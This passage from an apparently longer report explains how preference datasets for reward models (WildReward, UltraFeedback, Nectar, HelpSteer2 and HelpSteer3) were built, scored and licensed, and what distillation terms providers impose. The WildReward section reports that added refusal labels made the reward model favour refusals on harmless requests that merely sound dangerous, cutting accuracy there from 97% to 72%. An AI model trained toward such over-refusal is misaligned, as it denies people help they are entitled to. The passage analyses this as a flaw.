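3. The model looked for users who had complained about a justified refusal, and the researchers corrected those labels. There were about 572.
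4. The researchers discarded the remaining neutral replies.

This left about 186,000 records, each with a prompt, one response and a label from 1 (explicit rejection) to 4 (explicit satisfaction). The tenant's complaint would count as error correction, which is a 2. Since there is no second response to compare, this is not a preference dataset in the usual sense, and the Bradley-Terry penalty does not apply. The reward model instead estimates the probability that the label $y$ is above 1, above 2 and above 3, and adds them up:

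$$R = 1 + P(y>1) + P(y>2) + P(y>3)$$

If it assigns the rewritten letter, in order, probabilities of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.1, the score is 2.4. Training on the tenant's label of 2 would raise the first probability and lower the other two.

Unlike Bradley-Terry scores, these scores have a fixed meaning, so a developer can compare the letter with an answer to somebody else's chemistry question. In a test on 948 other WildChat responses, WildReward was better than conventional reward models at separating responses that users liked from those they disliked. However, Peng and colleagues labelled the test set by much the same method as WildReward's training data, which gave it an advantage.

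WildReward's results on standard benchmarks were mixed. The 8-billion-parameter version scored 86.0% on RewardBench, below seven of the eight conventional models in the comparison, which scored between 89.0% and 95.1%. But it scored 69.7% on the hard part of RM-Bench, which tests whether a reward model can ignore attractive presentation and pick the correct answer. The best of the other models scored 62.8%. Peng and colleagues think WildReward did better there because real users complain about long, polished answers that turn out to be wrong. That is plausible, but WildReward also started from Qwen3, a newer language model than the ones the other models started from, and the comparison can't separate the two causes.

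WildReward was also used to train a chatbot, Llama 3.1 8B. The chatbot wrote eight responses to each of about 20,000 prompts, and was trained to favour the one WildReward scored highest over the one it scored lowest. The chatbot's average across six benchmarks rose from 58.1 to 62.6, compared with 60.4 when a conventional reward model, ArmoRM, scored the responses.

The 572 corrected refusals made up only about 0.3% of the data but had a surprisingly large effect. With them, the 4-billion-parameter version ranked a proper refusal above a harmful response 90.4% of the time, compared with 28.5% without them. Peng and colleagues present this as a clear gain, but the added labels also made the model favour refusals too often. On harmless requests that merely sound dangerous, where the helpful response is the right one, its accuracy fell from 97.0% to 72.0%.

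Peng and colleagues licensed the labelled data under Apache 2.0. WildChat is under ODC-BY, so the Apache licence can cover only what they added.

They also tested whether training data from more users produces a better reward model. They compared pairs of equal-sized training sets, one with ten times as many users as the other, and the set with more users produced the better model at every size they tried. This is encouraging for logged conversations, since WildChat has hundreds of thousands of users, while about 20 people wrote most of HH-RLHF. The test doesn't show whether the benefit came from a wider range of opinions or of requests, because adding users also makes the prompts more varied.

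## UltraFeedback: pooled prompts and labels from GPT-4

UltraFeedback, from 2023, contains no human judgements, unlike WildReward, where an AI model interpreted what users had said about responses. A team based mainly at Tsinghua University in Beijing took about 64,000 prompts from six existing datasets, collected four AI responses to each, and had GPT-4 score them. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) argued in *UltraFeedback* that human labelling was too slow and expensive for open-source developers, whose preference datasets had stayed small or narrow as a result.

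### Six sources under one licence

Cui and colleagues used every question in TruthfulQA and in the training part of FalseQA, and sampled from four larger sources:

| Source | Prompts | Share | Who wrote the prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAN | 20,939 | 33% | researchers, who turned older academic datasets into instructions |
| ShareGPT | 19,949 | 31% | ChatGPT users |
| Evol-Instruct | 10,000 | 16% | ChatGPT, by making simpler instructions harder |
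| UltraChat | 9,929 | 16% | ChatGPT, playing the part of a user |
| FalseQA | 2,339 | 4% | people asked to write questions with a false premise |
| TruthfulQA | 811 | 1% | researchers |

FLAN supplied the most prompts, even though its tasks had been a poor match for the requests of OpenAI's customers. Cui and colleagues took 3,000 prompts from the part of FLAN that contains step-by-step reasoning and ten per task from the other three parts, which works out to roughly 1,800 tasks.

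*When Data is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to sort the UltraFeedback prompts by task. Requests for information made up 49%, while editing, role play, brainstorming and planning each made up only a few per cent. The tenant's request for a firmer letter is an editing task, so UltraFeedback has few prompts like it. The dataset also has no back-and-forth conversations, so it leaves out the follow-up questions that made ShareGPT useful.

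Later papers such as *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* (2026) list UltraFeedback under the MIT licence, but its sources have different terms. TruthfulQA is under Apache 2.0 and UltraChat under MIT. FLAN is also under Apache 2.0, although the academic datasets inside it have their own licences. FalseQA comes from a Tsinghua group that overlaps with UltraFeedback's, so permission was presumably easy to get. Evol-Instruct was released for non-commercial use only, and ShareGPT's users never granted a licence. Cui and colleagues credit the ShareGPT prompts to the Vicuna Team, which had said it did not plan to release its data, so it is unclear which copy UltraFeedback's prompts came from.

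Suppose one of the Evol-Instruct prompts asks for a letter to a landlord about damp, in under 150 words, that mentions two earlier complaints. It would have reached UltraFeedback like this:

1. Researchers wrote 175 sample tasks for a project called Self-Instruct.
2. A Stanford team showed those samples to an OpenAI model, which generated 52,000 instructions, including "Write a letter of complaint." Stanford released them under CC-BY-NC to accompany its chatbot, Alpaca.
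3. The Evol-Instruct team had ChatGPT rewrite the instructions several times, adding the damp, the word limit and the earlier complaints.
4. Cui and colleagues sampled the result and released it under MIT.

The prompt resembles the tenant's, but it didn't come from a tenant who needed the letter. The non-commercial condition applied at steps 2 and 3 but disappeared at step 4. This may have little effect in the United States, where probably nobody owns the parts that an AI model wrote. But a company that reads only UltraFeedback's licence would not know to check whether the earlier condition still matters.

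### Four responses, four scores each

For each prompt, Cui and colleagues picked four models at random from a pool of 17: GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Google's Bard and 14 open models, ten of them from the Llama family. They included strong and weak models from the same family so that a reward model could not simply learn to favour one family's style. They also gave each model a short principle to follow, such as being honest, to vary the responses.

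GPT-4 then read all four responses together and scored each from 1 to 5 on four qualities, using a written description of what each score meant. It also had to give reasons. For the tenant's letter, the scores might have looked like this:

| Response | Follows instructions | Truthful | Honest | Helpful | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm, polite letter | 5 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 4.75 |
| Firm, rude letter | 4 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 4.25 |
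| List of tips | 2 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 3.5 |
| Letter citing an invented law | 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2.5 |

Developers turn these scores into labels in different ways. Cui and colleagues compared the averages and got 340,025 pairs, or about five per prompt. Four responses can form six pairs, so GPT-4 presumably scored some of them equally. A popular simplified version, which Afzali and colleagues used, keeps one pair per prompt, made up of the highest-scoring response and one of the other three picked at random. *Shapley-based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization* (2025) instead pairs the highest with the lowest. Applied to the table above, that method would always train the reward model to avoid invented laws. The random method might train it to avoid rudeness, or to prefer letters to tips.

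Cui and colleagues also used the size of the gap between GPT-4's scores. They subtracted a margin, $m$, inside the usual training penalty:

$$-\ln \sigma(s_A - s_B - m)$$

The margin is the difference between the two averages, scaled to be at most 1. The earlier reward-model scores of 1.2 for the letter and 0.4 for the tips gave a penalty of 0.37. A margin of 0.5 raises that penalty to −ln σ(0.3), or about 0.55. The reward model therefore has to score the two responses further apart when GPT-4 rated one much better.

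Later in 2023, a group at Berkeley used a similar method to build Nectar. It has 183,000 prompts with seven responses each, according to The Decoder's *Starling-7B is a compact but capable LLM trained with AI feedback*. Seven responses form 21 pairs, so the dataset contains about 3.8 million comparisons. The group took the prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M, ShareGPT, HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback itself, among other sources, so they overlap heavily with those of other datasets.

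### What the reward model inherits from GPT-4

A reward model trained on these labels learns to predict GPT-4's judgements, including the mistaken ones. If GPT-4 gives higher scores to letters with headings, the reward model will too, whether or not tenants like the headings. In *Starling-RM-34B*, Zhu, Frick and colleagues warn that their reward model, which was trained on Nectar, probably shares GPT-4's preference for longer responses and certain formats.

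The labels are not especially noisy. Cui and colleagues asked three students to judge 400 pairs of responses, 100 of them from UltraFeedback, as a win, a tie or a loss. GPT-4 agreed with a student 59.7% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random guessing. Any two students agreed with each other between 54.7% and 58.1% of the time. A reward model trained only on UltraFeedback predicted the human labels in four other datasets fairly well, with an average accuracy of 66.8%.

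However, different people make different mistakes, which partly cancel out across a large dataset. One AI labeller is likely to repeat the same mistake across all 64,000 prompts, and collecting more of its labels doesn't correct it.

Cui and colleagues trained a chatbot with their reward model and compared it with older OpenAI models on three sets of test prompts. GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet and the students judged the same 266 pairs. The table shows how often each preferred the new chatbot:

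| Test prompts | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Sonnet | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | 83.9% | 95.1% | 78.5% |
| Evol-Instruct | 57.1% | 59.6% | 68.1% |
| UltraChat | 61.0% | 73.5% | 46.3% |
| Average | 67.3% | 76.1% | 64.3% |

GPT-4's average is close to the students' only because its ratings were higher than theirs on two tests and lower on the third. On the UltraChat prompts, it rated the chatbot trained on its own scores much higher than the students did, as one would expect if the chatbot had learned GPT-4's preferences, although the percentages suggest a sample of only about 40 pairs. Claude's ratings were even higher, so using a different company's model as the labeller would not necessarily have helped.

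GPT-4 was less reliable on questions with a right answer. On coding, maths and logic questions, it declared fewer ties than the students and more losses for the new chatbot. An expert then worked out the correct answers, and the results closely matched the students' judgements.

GPT-4 also scored some of its own responses. OpenAI's models received the highest scores on all four qualities, which Cui and colleagues consider consistent with the models' abilities. These models were probably the best in the pool in 2023, but we can't tell from the scores how much of their lead came from GPT-4 rating responses higher when they resembled its own.

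Another bias comes from the order in which an AI labeller reads the responses. Cui and colleagues tested SteamSHP, a Stanford reward model that reads two responses together, on HH-RLHF's helpfulness data. It picked the preferred response 72.0% of the time when that response came first, and 38.8% when it came second. GPT-4 may be much less susceptible, but it read four responses at once for UltraFeedback.

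Djuhera and colleagues checked the labels against a separate reward model's preferences, which matched only 70–80% of them. The match rate was about the same for HelpSteer, an Nvidia dataset labelled by people, so the mismatches do not show that GPT-4 is a worse labeller than a person. Mismatches can arise because the reward model makes mistakes or because the two responses in a pair are almost equal in quality.

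Better instructions for the AI labeller may not solve the problem. Cui and colleagues believed that detailed scoring guides made GPT-4 more reliable. *AIR* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested six ways of asking Llama 3.1 70B for scores and trained a chatbot on the labels from each. The simplest method, scoring one response at a time without a guide, produced the best chatbot, which averaged 43.45 across five benchmarks. The most elaborate method, comparing pairs using a detailed guide and explanations, produced one that averaged 40.33. He, Zhang and colleagues suspect that long checklists distract a model from a response's overall quality. Their results don't refute the UltraFeedback method, because the two teams used different labellers and tests.

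### TruthfulQA questions in the training data

TruthfulQA is a test of 817 questions that invite popular misconceptions, such as what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot. UltraFeedback contains nearly all of these questions, so anyone who trains a model on UltraFeedback and then reports its TruthfulQA score is testing it on questions from its training data.

The contamination probably extends to TruthfulQA's answers. Cui and colleagues chose the dataset partly because it comes with reference answers, which make a response's honesty easier to judge. If GPT-4 followed those answers when rating responses, the preferred responses will tend to agree with the test's answer key.

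Cui and colleagues checked for contamination only from the three sets of chat prompts they used to test their own chatbot. They searched for matching runs of 13 words or word fragments and removed 48 prompts. They advised other developers to check UltraFeedback against their own tests before using it. Ai2 later published a copy without the TruthfulQA questions. The original release records each prompt's source, so developers can also remove those questions without searching for matches.

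A higher TruthfulQA score doesn't prove that a model benefited from the overlap. Djuhera and colleagues trained a Llama model on several preference datasets, and UltraFeedback raised its score from 46.8 to 50.3, while a dataset made up entirely of programming tasks raised it to 56.2. Contamination makes UltraFeedback's gain hard to interpret, but scores can clearly rise for other reasons.

Datasets that reuse the prompts can have the same problem. Zhu and colleagues' reward model, which was trained on Nectar, scored 71.2% on TruthfulQA. Nectar includes prompts from UltraFeedback, so unless the group removed the TruthfulQA questions, this result has the same weakness.

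### What OpenAI, Anthropic and Google forbid

*Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) describes training on UltraFeedback as distillation, which means training one model on another's output. The main American model providers all restrict distillation.

OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) forbids users to "use Output to develop models that compete with OpenAI". Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) forbids using its services "to develop any products or services that compete with our Services", including by training AI models, or helping another person to do so. Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* forbids using the service to "develop models that compete with the Services".

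Similar restrictions applied when Cui and colleagues built UltraFeedback. Google's *Generative AI Additional Terms of Service* (2023) was broader than the current version and prohibited using the covered services to "develop machine learning models or related technology", whether or not the result competed with Google's. Meta's licence for Llama 2, which also generated some of the responses, prohibited using the model's output to improve other language models.

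OpenAI's *Business Terms* (2023) contained an exception that may matter for reward models. Customers could use output to train models "primarily intended to categorize, classify, or organize data", provided they did not distribute the models or sell access to them. The May 2025 version of OpenAI's agreement for business customers keeps this exception. A reward model that a company uses only to sort its own documents might well qualify, but one that it publishes does not. It is harder to say whether a private reward model qualifies if it helps to train a competing chatbot, because OpenAI could argue that the company had used GPT-4's output to develop the chatbot too.

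Other developers allow distillation. DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence in January 2025 and explicitly allowed people to use it to train other models. Alibaba's Qwen3 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b are under Apache 2.0. Meta has allowed distillation since Llama 3.1, subject to the naming rule. A developer can now get AI labels without accepting a ban on competing models, which was much harder in 2023.

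### A company that only downloads the file

Nvidia's researchers regard datasets like UltraFeedback as a legal risk for companies because of these terms. Others argue that a contract binds only the people who accepted it, and that AI output has no copyright. The disagreement matters, for example, to a company that downloads UltraFeedback from Hugging Face, trains a reward model on it, and uses that model to improve a chatbot it sells.

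The company has a strong contract argument here because it did not ask GPT-4 for the scores, so it did not need to accept OpenAI's terms to get them. Even if it has its own OpenAI account, the ban, read literally, does not cover scores that GPT-4 gave to researchers in Beijing. The business agreement defines a customer's "Output" as what comes back in response to input from that customer and its users, and says that responses generated for other users are "not considered Customer's Output". Anthropic's and Google's clauses restrict what people do with their services, and downloading a file from Hugging Face does not involve using those services.

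OpenAI would also struggle to bring a copyright claim over machine-written scores and critiques. Its terms transfer its rights in the output, "if any", to the customer. If anyone did own copyright in GPT-4's critiques, it would more likely be Cui and colleagues, who released them under the MIT license.

Nvidia's caution still makes sense. OpenAI could claim that the company had knowingly helped others to break their contracts. That claim would be hard to win because anyone could download the file, but defending against it would cost money. OpenAI can also suspend a customer it believes has broken its terms, without going to court. A company whose products depend on GPT models might fear that more than a lawsuit. Courts outside the United States may recognise copyright in AI output, as the Beijing court did. And neither argument deals with the ShareGPT prompts, which people wrote.

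OpenAI's terms probably do not bind an American company that only downloads UltraFeedback. But if the company pays OpenAI to score another 50,000 prompts with GPT-4, it becomes an OpenAI customer and the new scores are its own output. The terms then bar it from using those scores to develop a competing chatbot.

Nectar is riskier to use because its publishers passed on the restriction. Zhu and colleagues license their reward model as Apache 2.0 "under the condition that the dataset is not used to compete with OpenAI". Further down the same page, they say the dataset and model are for non-commercial use only. *Starling-LM-7B-alpha* (2023), the page for a chatbot from the same project, includes the same limit. A company that downloads Nectar cannot claim it was not told about OpenAI's terms. If it ignores the conditions, it may also be breaking its agreement with the Berkeley group, whatever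 rights OpenAI has.

### Closed accounts and public accusations

Providers have mostly enforced these clauses by closing accounts and publicly accusing competitors. In January 2025, OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had distilled its models. That August, Wired reported that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access to Claude because OpenAI had broken Anthropic's terms.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek used Claude as a reward model by having it grade responses against a list of criteria. UltraFeedback used GPT-4 in much the same way, though Anthropic also objected to the fake accounts and the scale of the operation.

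These accusations all concern companies that allegedly used the services themselves, not companies that downloaded a public dataset. No court appears to have ruled on whether a provider can stop either kind of company from training on its output. OpenAI's agreements make a public ruling less likely because they require most disputes with customers to go to private arbitration. The agreements allow OpenAI to ask a court to stop unauthorised use of its services, but a company that only downloaded UltraFeedback could reply that it had never used those services.

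## HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3: keeping the user's words and replacing the chatbot's

Nvidia released two preference datasets, HelpSteer2 in 2024 and HelpSteer3-Preference in 2025, both under CC-BY-4.0. It wanted real users' prompts without any of OpenAI's output, such as the GPT-4 scores in UltraFeedback, so it kept what people had typed into ChatGPT, deleted ChatGPT's replies, and had other models write new ones. This removes most of the difficulty with OpenAI's terms, but some user messages now respond to deleted replies, and the users may still own what they wrote.

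### HelpSteer: business prompts made to order

Nvidia's first preference dataset, HelpSteer (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023), avoided the problem because it contained no chatbot users' prompts. The team had been training models on Open Assistant and found them weak at rewriting, summarising, classifying, extracting information and answering questions about a supplied text. They suspected that Open Assistant's volunteers avoided such tasks because the prompts are long, so they collected 10,459 prompts with an emphasis on these tasks. Scale AI, a data-labelling company, wrote about half, and the rest came from templates.

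The HelpSteer prompts average 2,492 characters, compared with 398 for Open Assistant. They cover tasks like the tenant's request to rewrite a pasted letter. But none of them has follow-up messages, and they came from a vendor and a set of templates rather than from people who needed the answers.

An Nvidia model with 43 billion parameters wrote four responses to each prompt. About 200 American annotators rated the responses from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. After quality checks, 37,120 rated responses remained.

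### How a ShareGPT conversation became a HelpSteer2 prompt

Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) took more than 95% of the prompts in *HelpSteer2* from ShareGPT. They added a few of Nvidia's own for business tasks, such as summarisation, that ShareGPT was less likely to contain.

Suppose the tenant had published a conversation with three user turns on ShareGPT. In the first, the tenant pastes in the draft letter and asks for a firmer version. ChatGPT's version gives the landlord a fortnight to reply. The tenant then asks ChatGPT to shorten the deadline to a week, and finally to cut the letter to eighty words. The conversation would have gone through these steps:

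1. Nvidia deletes ChatGPT's replies and keeps the tenant's three messages.
2. Software removes prompts that are not in English or that contain program code, because Nvidia's American annotators might not be able to judge them. The tenant's messages pass.
3. A clustering program sorts the prompts into about 1,000 topics, and Nvidia samples evenly from each. The tenant's messages might land among formal complaints.
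4. An Nvidia model rates the prompt's complexity from 1 to 5, based on the number of instructions and constraints. Level 5 gets twice the weight of each other level, so the hardest prompts should make up a third of the sample and each of the other levels a sixth.
5. A model with 22 billion parameters writes new replies to the first two messages.
6. Two different sources each answer the third message. Nvidia's own models wrote 86% of these responses, the open model Mixtral 8%, and Scale AI's workers 6%.
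7. At least three annotators rate both responses on the same five qualities as in HelpSteer. The response with the higher helpfulness rating counts as the preferred one.

About 1,000 annotators took part. When the first three annotators for a response disagreed strongly, Nvidia brought in two more and kept the three most similar sets of ratings. If even those were too far apart, Nvidia dropped the prompt. Nvidia and Scale AI discarded about half of all the ratings. The finished dataset has 10,681 prompts, about 11 per topic.

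Step 2 removed a large part of what people had used ChatGPT for, because programming was ShareGPT's most prominent topic and nearly 30% of its conversations were not in English. Step 3 gave rare topics as much space as popular ones, but this matters less because ShareGPT's proportions never reliably reflected ordinary use.

Annotators also had to skip any prompt that contained personal details such as a name, an address or a phone number, so the tenant's letter should drop out at step 7 if it begins "Dear Mr Okafor". The rule protects people's privacy, but it probably also removes many of the documents that people paste into chatbots, because letters, CVs and emails usually contain names.

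### Writing a reply to fit the next question

An ordinary chatbot would be bad at step 5 because it writes each reply without knowing what the user will say next. It might write a good letter without a deadline, and the tenant's next message would then make no sense. Wang and colleagues trained the 22-billion-parameter model to avoid this.

The researchers began with a model that had learned to follow instructions from HelpSteer, Open Assistant and other permissively licensed data. They then trained it on HH-RLHF conversations with the assistant turns hidden. The model received all the user turns at once and learned to fill in the missing replies in order, so it could use the user's second and third messages when writing its first reply.

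Next, they trained a reward model on Open Assistant's conversation trees, treating the reply that led to the rest of the conversation as preferred and another reply to the same message as rejected. They then trained the 22-billion-parameter model against this reward model, which made it better at writing replies that fit the rest of the conversation.

For each gap, the finished model wrote 16 candidate replies. Three other models ranked them, and the candidate with the best average rank went into the dataset. With invented ranks, three of the 16 candidates for the tenant's first gap might look like this:

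| Candidate | Fits the whole conversation | Makes the user's next message likely | Is helpful and safe | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firmer letter with a fortnight's deadline | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2.0 |
| Better letter with no deadline | 6 | 9 | 1 | 5.3 |
| List of tips | 14 | 12 | 10 | 12.0 |

The letter with the deadline is chosen, even though the second letter is better written. Wang and colleagues say they wanted a coherent conversation rather than the best possible reply at every turn. In their own example, a user wants to calm a friend who is about to resign, then asks for a joke about people resigning. The new reply to the first message suggests trying humour, which leads naturally to the request for a joke.

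### When the user answers text that is gone

As a side effect, this method can require the model to repeat ChatGPT's mistakes without having seen them. Suppose the tenant's second message had been "You left out that I've already written three times." If the model writes a better letter that includes this detail, the tenant's complaint becomes false and the conversation is no longer coherent.

Either way, a developer can no longer use the complaint to judge ChatGPT's letter. WildReward's labels came from reactions like this one, so a developer who applied its method to a HelpSteer2 conversation couldn't expect to get a real user's opinion of the replies.

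Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some of the rebuilt conversations contain contradictions or unhelpful replies. They do not consider this a major problem, because annotators can still judge the last response in context. Under their guidelines, annotators rate how well the response handles a conversation that begins nonsensically.

That instruction produces a usable label, but perhaps for a different skill. Suppose the new replies never included a letter, and the tenant's last message asks to cut "it" to eighty words. A response that asks what "it" refers to would deserve a high rating, even though the real tenant, who had a letter on the screen, would have found the question baffling. The label would teach the reward model about handling confused conversations rather than shortening letters.

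About 29% of HelpSteer2's samples have more than one user turn, and the problem can affect only those. Nobody has published how many it affected.

### HelpSteer3-Preference: more languages, code and a contract with Mistral

Nvidia returned to the prompts it had left out of HelpSteer2. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, took coding and non-English prompts from ShareGPT and hired people who could judge them. They took the other prompts from WildChat to avoid reusing those in HelpSteer2. The dataset has 40,476 samples:

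| Subset | Samples | Source of prompts | Extra requirement for annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 18,638 | WildChat | none |
| Science, technology, engineering and maths (STEM) | 4,918 | WildChat | a relevant degree |
| Code | 8,857 | ShareGPT | work experience in software |
| Multilingual | 8,063 | ShareGPT | fluency in the language |

More than 6,400 annotators from 77 countries or regions took part. The prompts cover 14 programming languages and 13 natural languages besides English, roughly in proportion to how often they appear in ShareGPT. Python therefore accounts for 38% of the code subset and Chinese for 30% of the multilingual one. The dataset has no coding prompts in languages other than English, such as a request in Korean to fix a script.

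A companion dataset, described in *HelpSteer3* by Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), contains written feedback on the same prompts and responses. To choose the prompts, the team sorted those from WildChat into about 4,400 topics, sampled evenly across the topics, and gave extra weight to complex prompts. They also dropped prompts under ten characters, which were mostly greetings, and any that mentioned OpenAI or ChatGPT.

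The instructions narrowed the coverage further by requiring annotators to skip requests for medical, legal, financial or insurance advice. If the tenant had asked whether it was lawful to withhold rent until the landlord fixed the damp, the question should not be in HelpSteer3-Preference. Questions about rashes, which Community Alignment also tended to miss, should be absent too. SHP, which is drawn from Reddit, includes both kinds of question, although Nvidia's data is more carefully labelled.

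Seventeen models wrote the responses, and Nvidia chose only models it could use commercially. For two of them, Codestral 22B and Mistral Large 2, Nvidia signed a contract with their developer, Mistral, that let it release the responses under a permissive licence. PRISM's publishers had no such permission for their chatbots' responses, but a company that can negotiate with a model's owner may be able to get it.

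The same 17 models also wrote the missing assistant turns. They were general chat models, unlike the specially trained model used for HelpSteer2. Wang and colleagues read about a hundred of the rebuilt conversations before labelling began and found that unnatural ones were rare. They add that the unnatural ones might help by making models more robust to ambiguous requests. The sample suggests that most of the conversations make sense, but it could easily miss a fault that affects one in a hundred.

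### Labels that favour agreement

The HelpSteer3-Preference annotators compared the two responses directly, on a scale from −3 (the first is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no zero. Three to five annotators judged each pair. Nvidia kept the three most similar scores, averaged them and rounded the result. If four annotators gave 2, 3, 2 and −1, Nvidia would drop the −1, average the rest to 2.33, and record a 2. If the three most similar scores differed by more than two points, Nvidia dropped the pair.

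The finished labels agree closely with one another, scoring 0.89 on a standard measure where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. But the filter accounts for much of this. Nvidia had already published similar comparisons for the HelpSteer2 responses, and *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) reports that removing outlying scores and disputed pairs raised agreement between the labels from 0.49 to 0.84.

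Removing disputed pairs gives a reward model cleaner data, but it also removes prompts on which reasonable people want different things, the kind PRISM set out to collect. A developer studying how people differ on how firm a letter to a landlord should be will find little of that disagreement left in the data.

### The 2025 scores and what has overtaken them

By 2025 RewardBench was no longer much use for comparing the best reward models, since several scored above 95%. It also contained accidental clues to which answer was better. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) gives the example of maths questions in which the better answer often puts its result in a box and the worse one puts it after the word "Answer", so a reward model can do well on them by learning the format.

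Wang and colleagues therefore used RM-Bench and JudgeBench, a test in which a model picks the correct response to difficult questions about knowledge, reasoning, maths and code. They reported 82.4% on RM-Bench and 73.7% on JudgeBench, compared with previous bests of 70.1% and 64.3%.

The two scores come from different reward models, both built on Llama 3.3 70B. The model that scored 82.4% on RM-Bench was trained only on the multilingual subset, and the one that scored 73.7% on JudgeBench was trained only on the three English subsets. Training on all the data lowered the scores to 78.5% on RM-Bench and 68.9% on JudgeBench.

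Response length explains part of the difference. When both responses were short, the English model picked the correct one 84.6% of the time and the multilingual model 84.7%. When the wrong response was long and the correct one short, the English model's accuracy fell to 59.8%, while the multilingual model's fell only to 78.3%.

Still, the chatbot trained with the English reward model scored much higher. Wang and colleagues used each reward model to train a copy of Llama 3.3, then tested the copies on Arena Hard, which uses an AI to judge answers to 500 difficult prompts from Chatbot Arena. The score rose from 62.4 to 87.0 with the English reward model, but only to 69.8 with the multilingual one. Each copy was also trained on prompts from its reward model's own subset, so the gap may come from the prompts, the reward model or both. Either way, RM-Bench scores alone are not a safe basis for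 choosing a dataset.

Only part of the improvement over the previous best scores comes from the new data. The same Llama model trained on HelpSteer2-Preference scored 77.3% on RM-Bench and 68.6% on JudgeBench. Training it on HelpSteer3-Preference instead raised each score by about five points.

Other models have since passed these scores. The first, in the same paper, were generative reward models, which write a critique before giving a score. The best of them reached 85.5% on RM-Bench and 78.6% on JudgeBench by averaging 32 attempts, although even a single attempt takes more than 100 times as much computing as an ordinary reward model. In July 2025, *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reported 82.6% on RM-Bench for an ordinary reward model with only 8 billion parameters.

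Researchers still use the dataset, partly because its annotators had to explain their choices. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) breaks these explanations into checklists and trains generative reward models to give the same reasons people do. Its larger model had the highest average score across RM-Bench and JudgeBench among the models compared. For *Judging the Justification* (October 2026), Sun, Bai and colleagues trained 8-billion-parameter models on about 12,000 samples from HelpSteer3-Preference, divided evenly among the four subsets. The better one scored 76.2% on RM-Bench, which was not a new record.

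### Four datasets, one base model

Nvidia's comparison of its own data with older datasets is the most direct evidence that HelpSteer2 was an improvement. Wang and colleagues trained four copies of Llama 3 70B, each on a different dataset, and tested them on RewardBench. The table also shows "hard chat", the part of the test that asks a model to tell a great response from a good one:

| Dataset | RewardBench | Hard chat | Who wrote the responses | Average response (characters) | Labels |
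|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 66.1% | 59.7% | one Nvidia model | 497 | one annotator's ratings |
| HH-RLHF | 73.9% | 54.6% | Anthropic's early models | 311 | one crowdworker's choice |
| Open Assistant | 79.1% | 59.2% | mostly volunteers | 396 | several volunteers' rankings |
| HelpSteer2 | 88.8% | 80.3% | mostly newer Nvidia models | 1,493 | at least three annotators' ratings |

HelpSteer2 won by almost ten points with about 10,000 pairs, far fewer than HH-RLHF. HelpSteer, which has business prompts, came last. The change to ShareGPT prompts could explain HelpSteer2's gain, but so could the changes to the responses and labels shown in the table. HelpSteer2's responses are three times as long as HelpSteer's and come from better models, and its labels combine several people's judgements.

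The scoring also helped HelpSteer2. Its reward model predicts five ratings, which Wang and colleagues combined like this:

$$\text{score} = 0.65\,h + 0.8\,c + 0.45\,k + 0.55\,x - 0.4\,v$$

Here $h$ is helpfulness, $c$ correctness, $k$ coherence, $x$ complexity and $v$ verbosity. Suppose the model rates one version of the tenant's letter 4, 4, 4, 1 and 2 on these qualities, in that order. The score is 2.6 + 3.2 + 1.8 + 0.55 − 0.8, or 7.35. A wordier version, with a verbosity of 3 and the same other ratings, gets 6.95. The researchers searched for the weights that worked best on RewardBench, so they partly fitted the model to that test. HH-RLHF doesn't have separate ratings that could be weighted this way.

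HelpSteer2-Preference gives a sense of how much the score can move when the prompts stay the same. Wang and colleagues kept HelpSteer2's prompts and responses and varied the labels and the training method. One of their methods multiplies the usual penalty by the strength of the preference, $m$, which is 1, 2 or 3:

$$-m \ln \sigma(s_A - s_B)$$

In the earlier example of the letter and the tips, the ordinary penalty was 0.37. If the annotators thought the letter much better, the penalty becomes 1.11, and the model learns more from that pair. This change alone raised the RewardBench score from 91.5% to 92.7%. Scores for all the methods tested ranged from 86.1% to 94.1%. Starting from a newer Llama model also seems to matter, since training it on the original five ratings gave 92.4%, compared with 88.8% for Llama 3.

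Those differences are smaller than the 22.7 points between HelpSteer and HelpSteer2, so the prompts may well have contributed. To find out how much, someone would have to give both sets of prompts to the same models, hire the same annotators, and train on the results in the same way.

The ranking also depends on the test. RewardBench has an optional section made from older datasets' test records, including some from HH-RLHF and SHP. On that section, HH-RLHF came first with 68.8% and HelpSteer2 last with 66.5%. Wang and colleagues reasonably left the section out of the overall score because it favours models trained on those older datasets. But the result also shows that training on HelpSteer2 does not make a model better at predicting the preferences of every group of people.

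### Did missing multiple-choice prompts lower TruthfulQA?

In the HelpSteer2 paper, Wang and colleagues trained a chatbot on the dataset's prompts with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a form of reinforcement learning that uses the reward model's scores. The chatbot's TruthfulQA score fell from 60.3% to 56.3%, a drop that seems to be linked to a gap in the prompts.

They used a multiple-choice version of the test, which measures how much probability the chatbot assigns to the true options. They suspect that HelpSteer2 contains few multiple-choice prompts, so the chatbot got worse at answering them as it trained on other kinds. This is plausible, because people who share their ChatGPT conversations have rarely asked it multiple-choice questions.

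Another result in the same paper complicates this explanation. The researchers also trained the chatbot on HelpSteer2 with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses the preferred and rejected responses directly and needs no reward model. The TruthfulQA score rose to 63.2%, despite the same shortage of multiple-choice prompts. They attribute the rise to the labels, which usually favoured the more accurate response because annotators' helpfulness ratings closely followed their correctness ratings.

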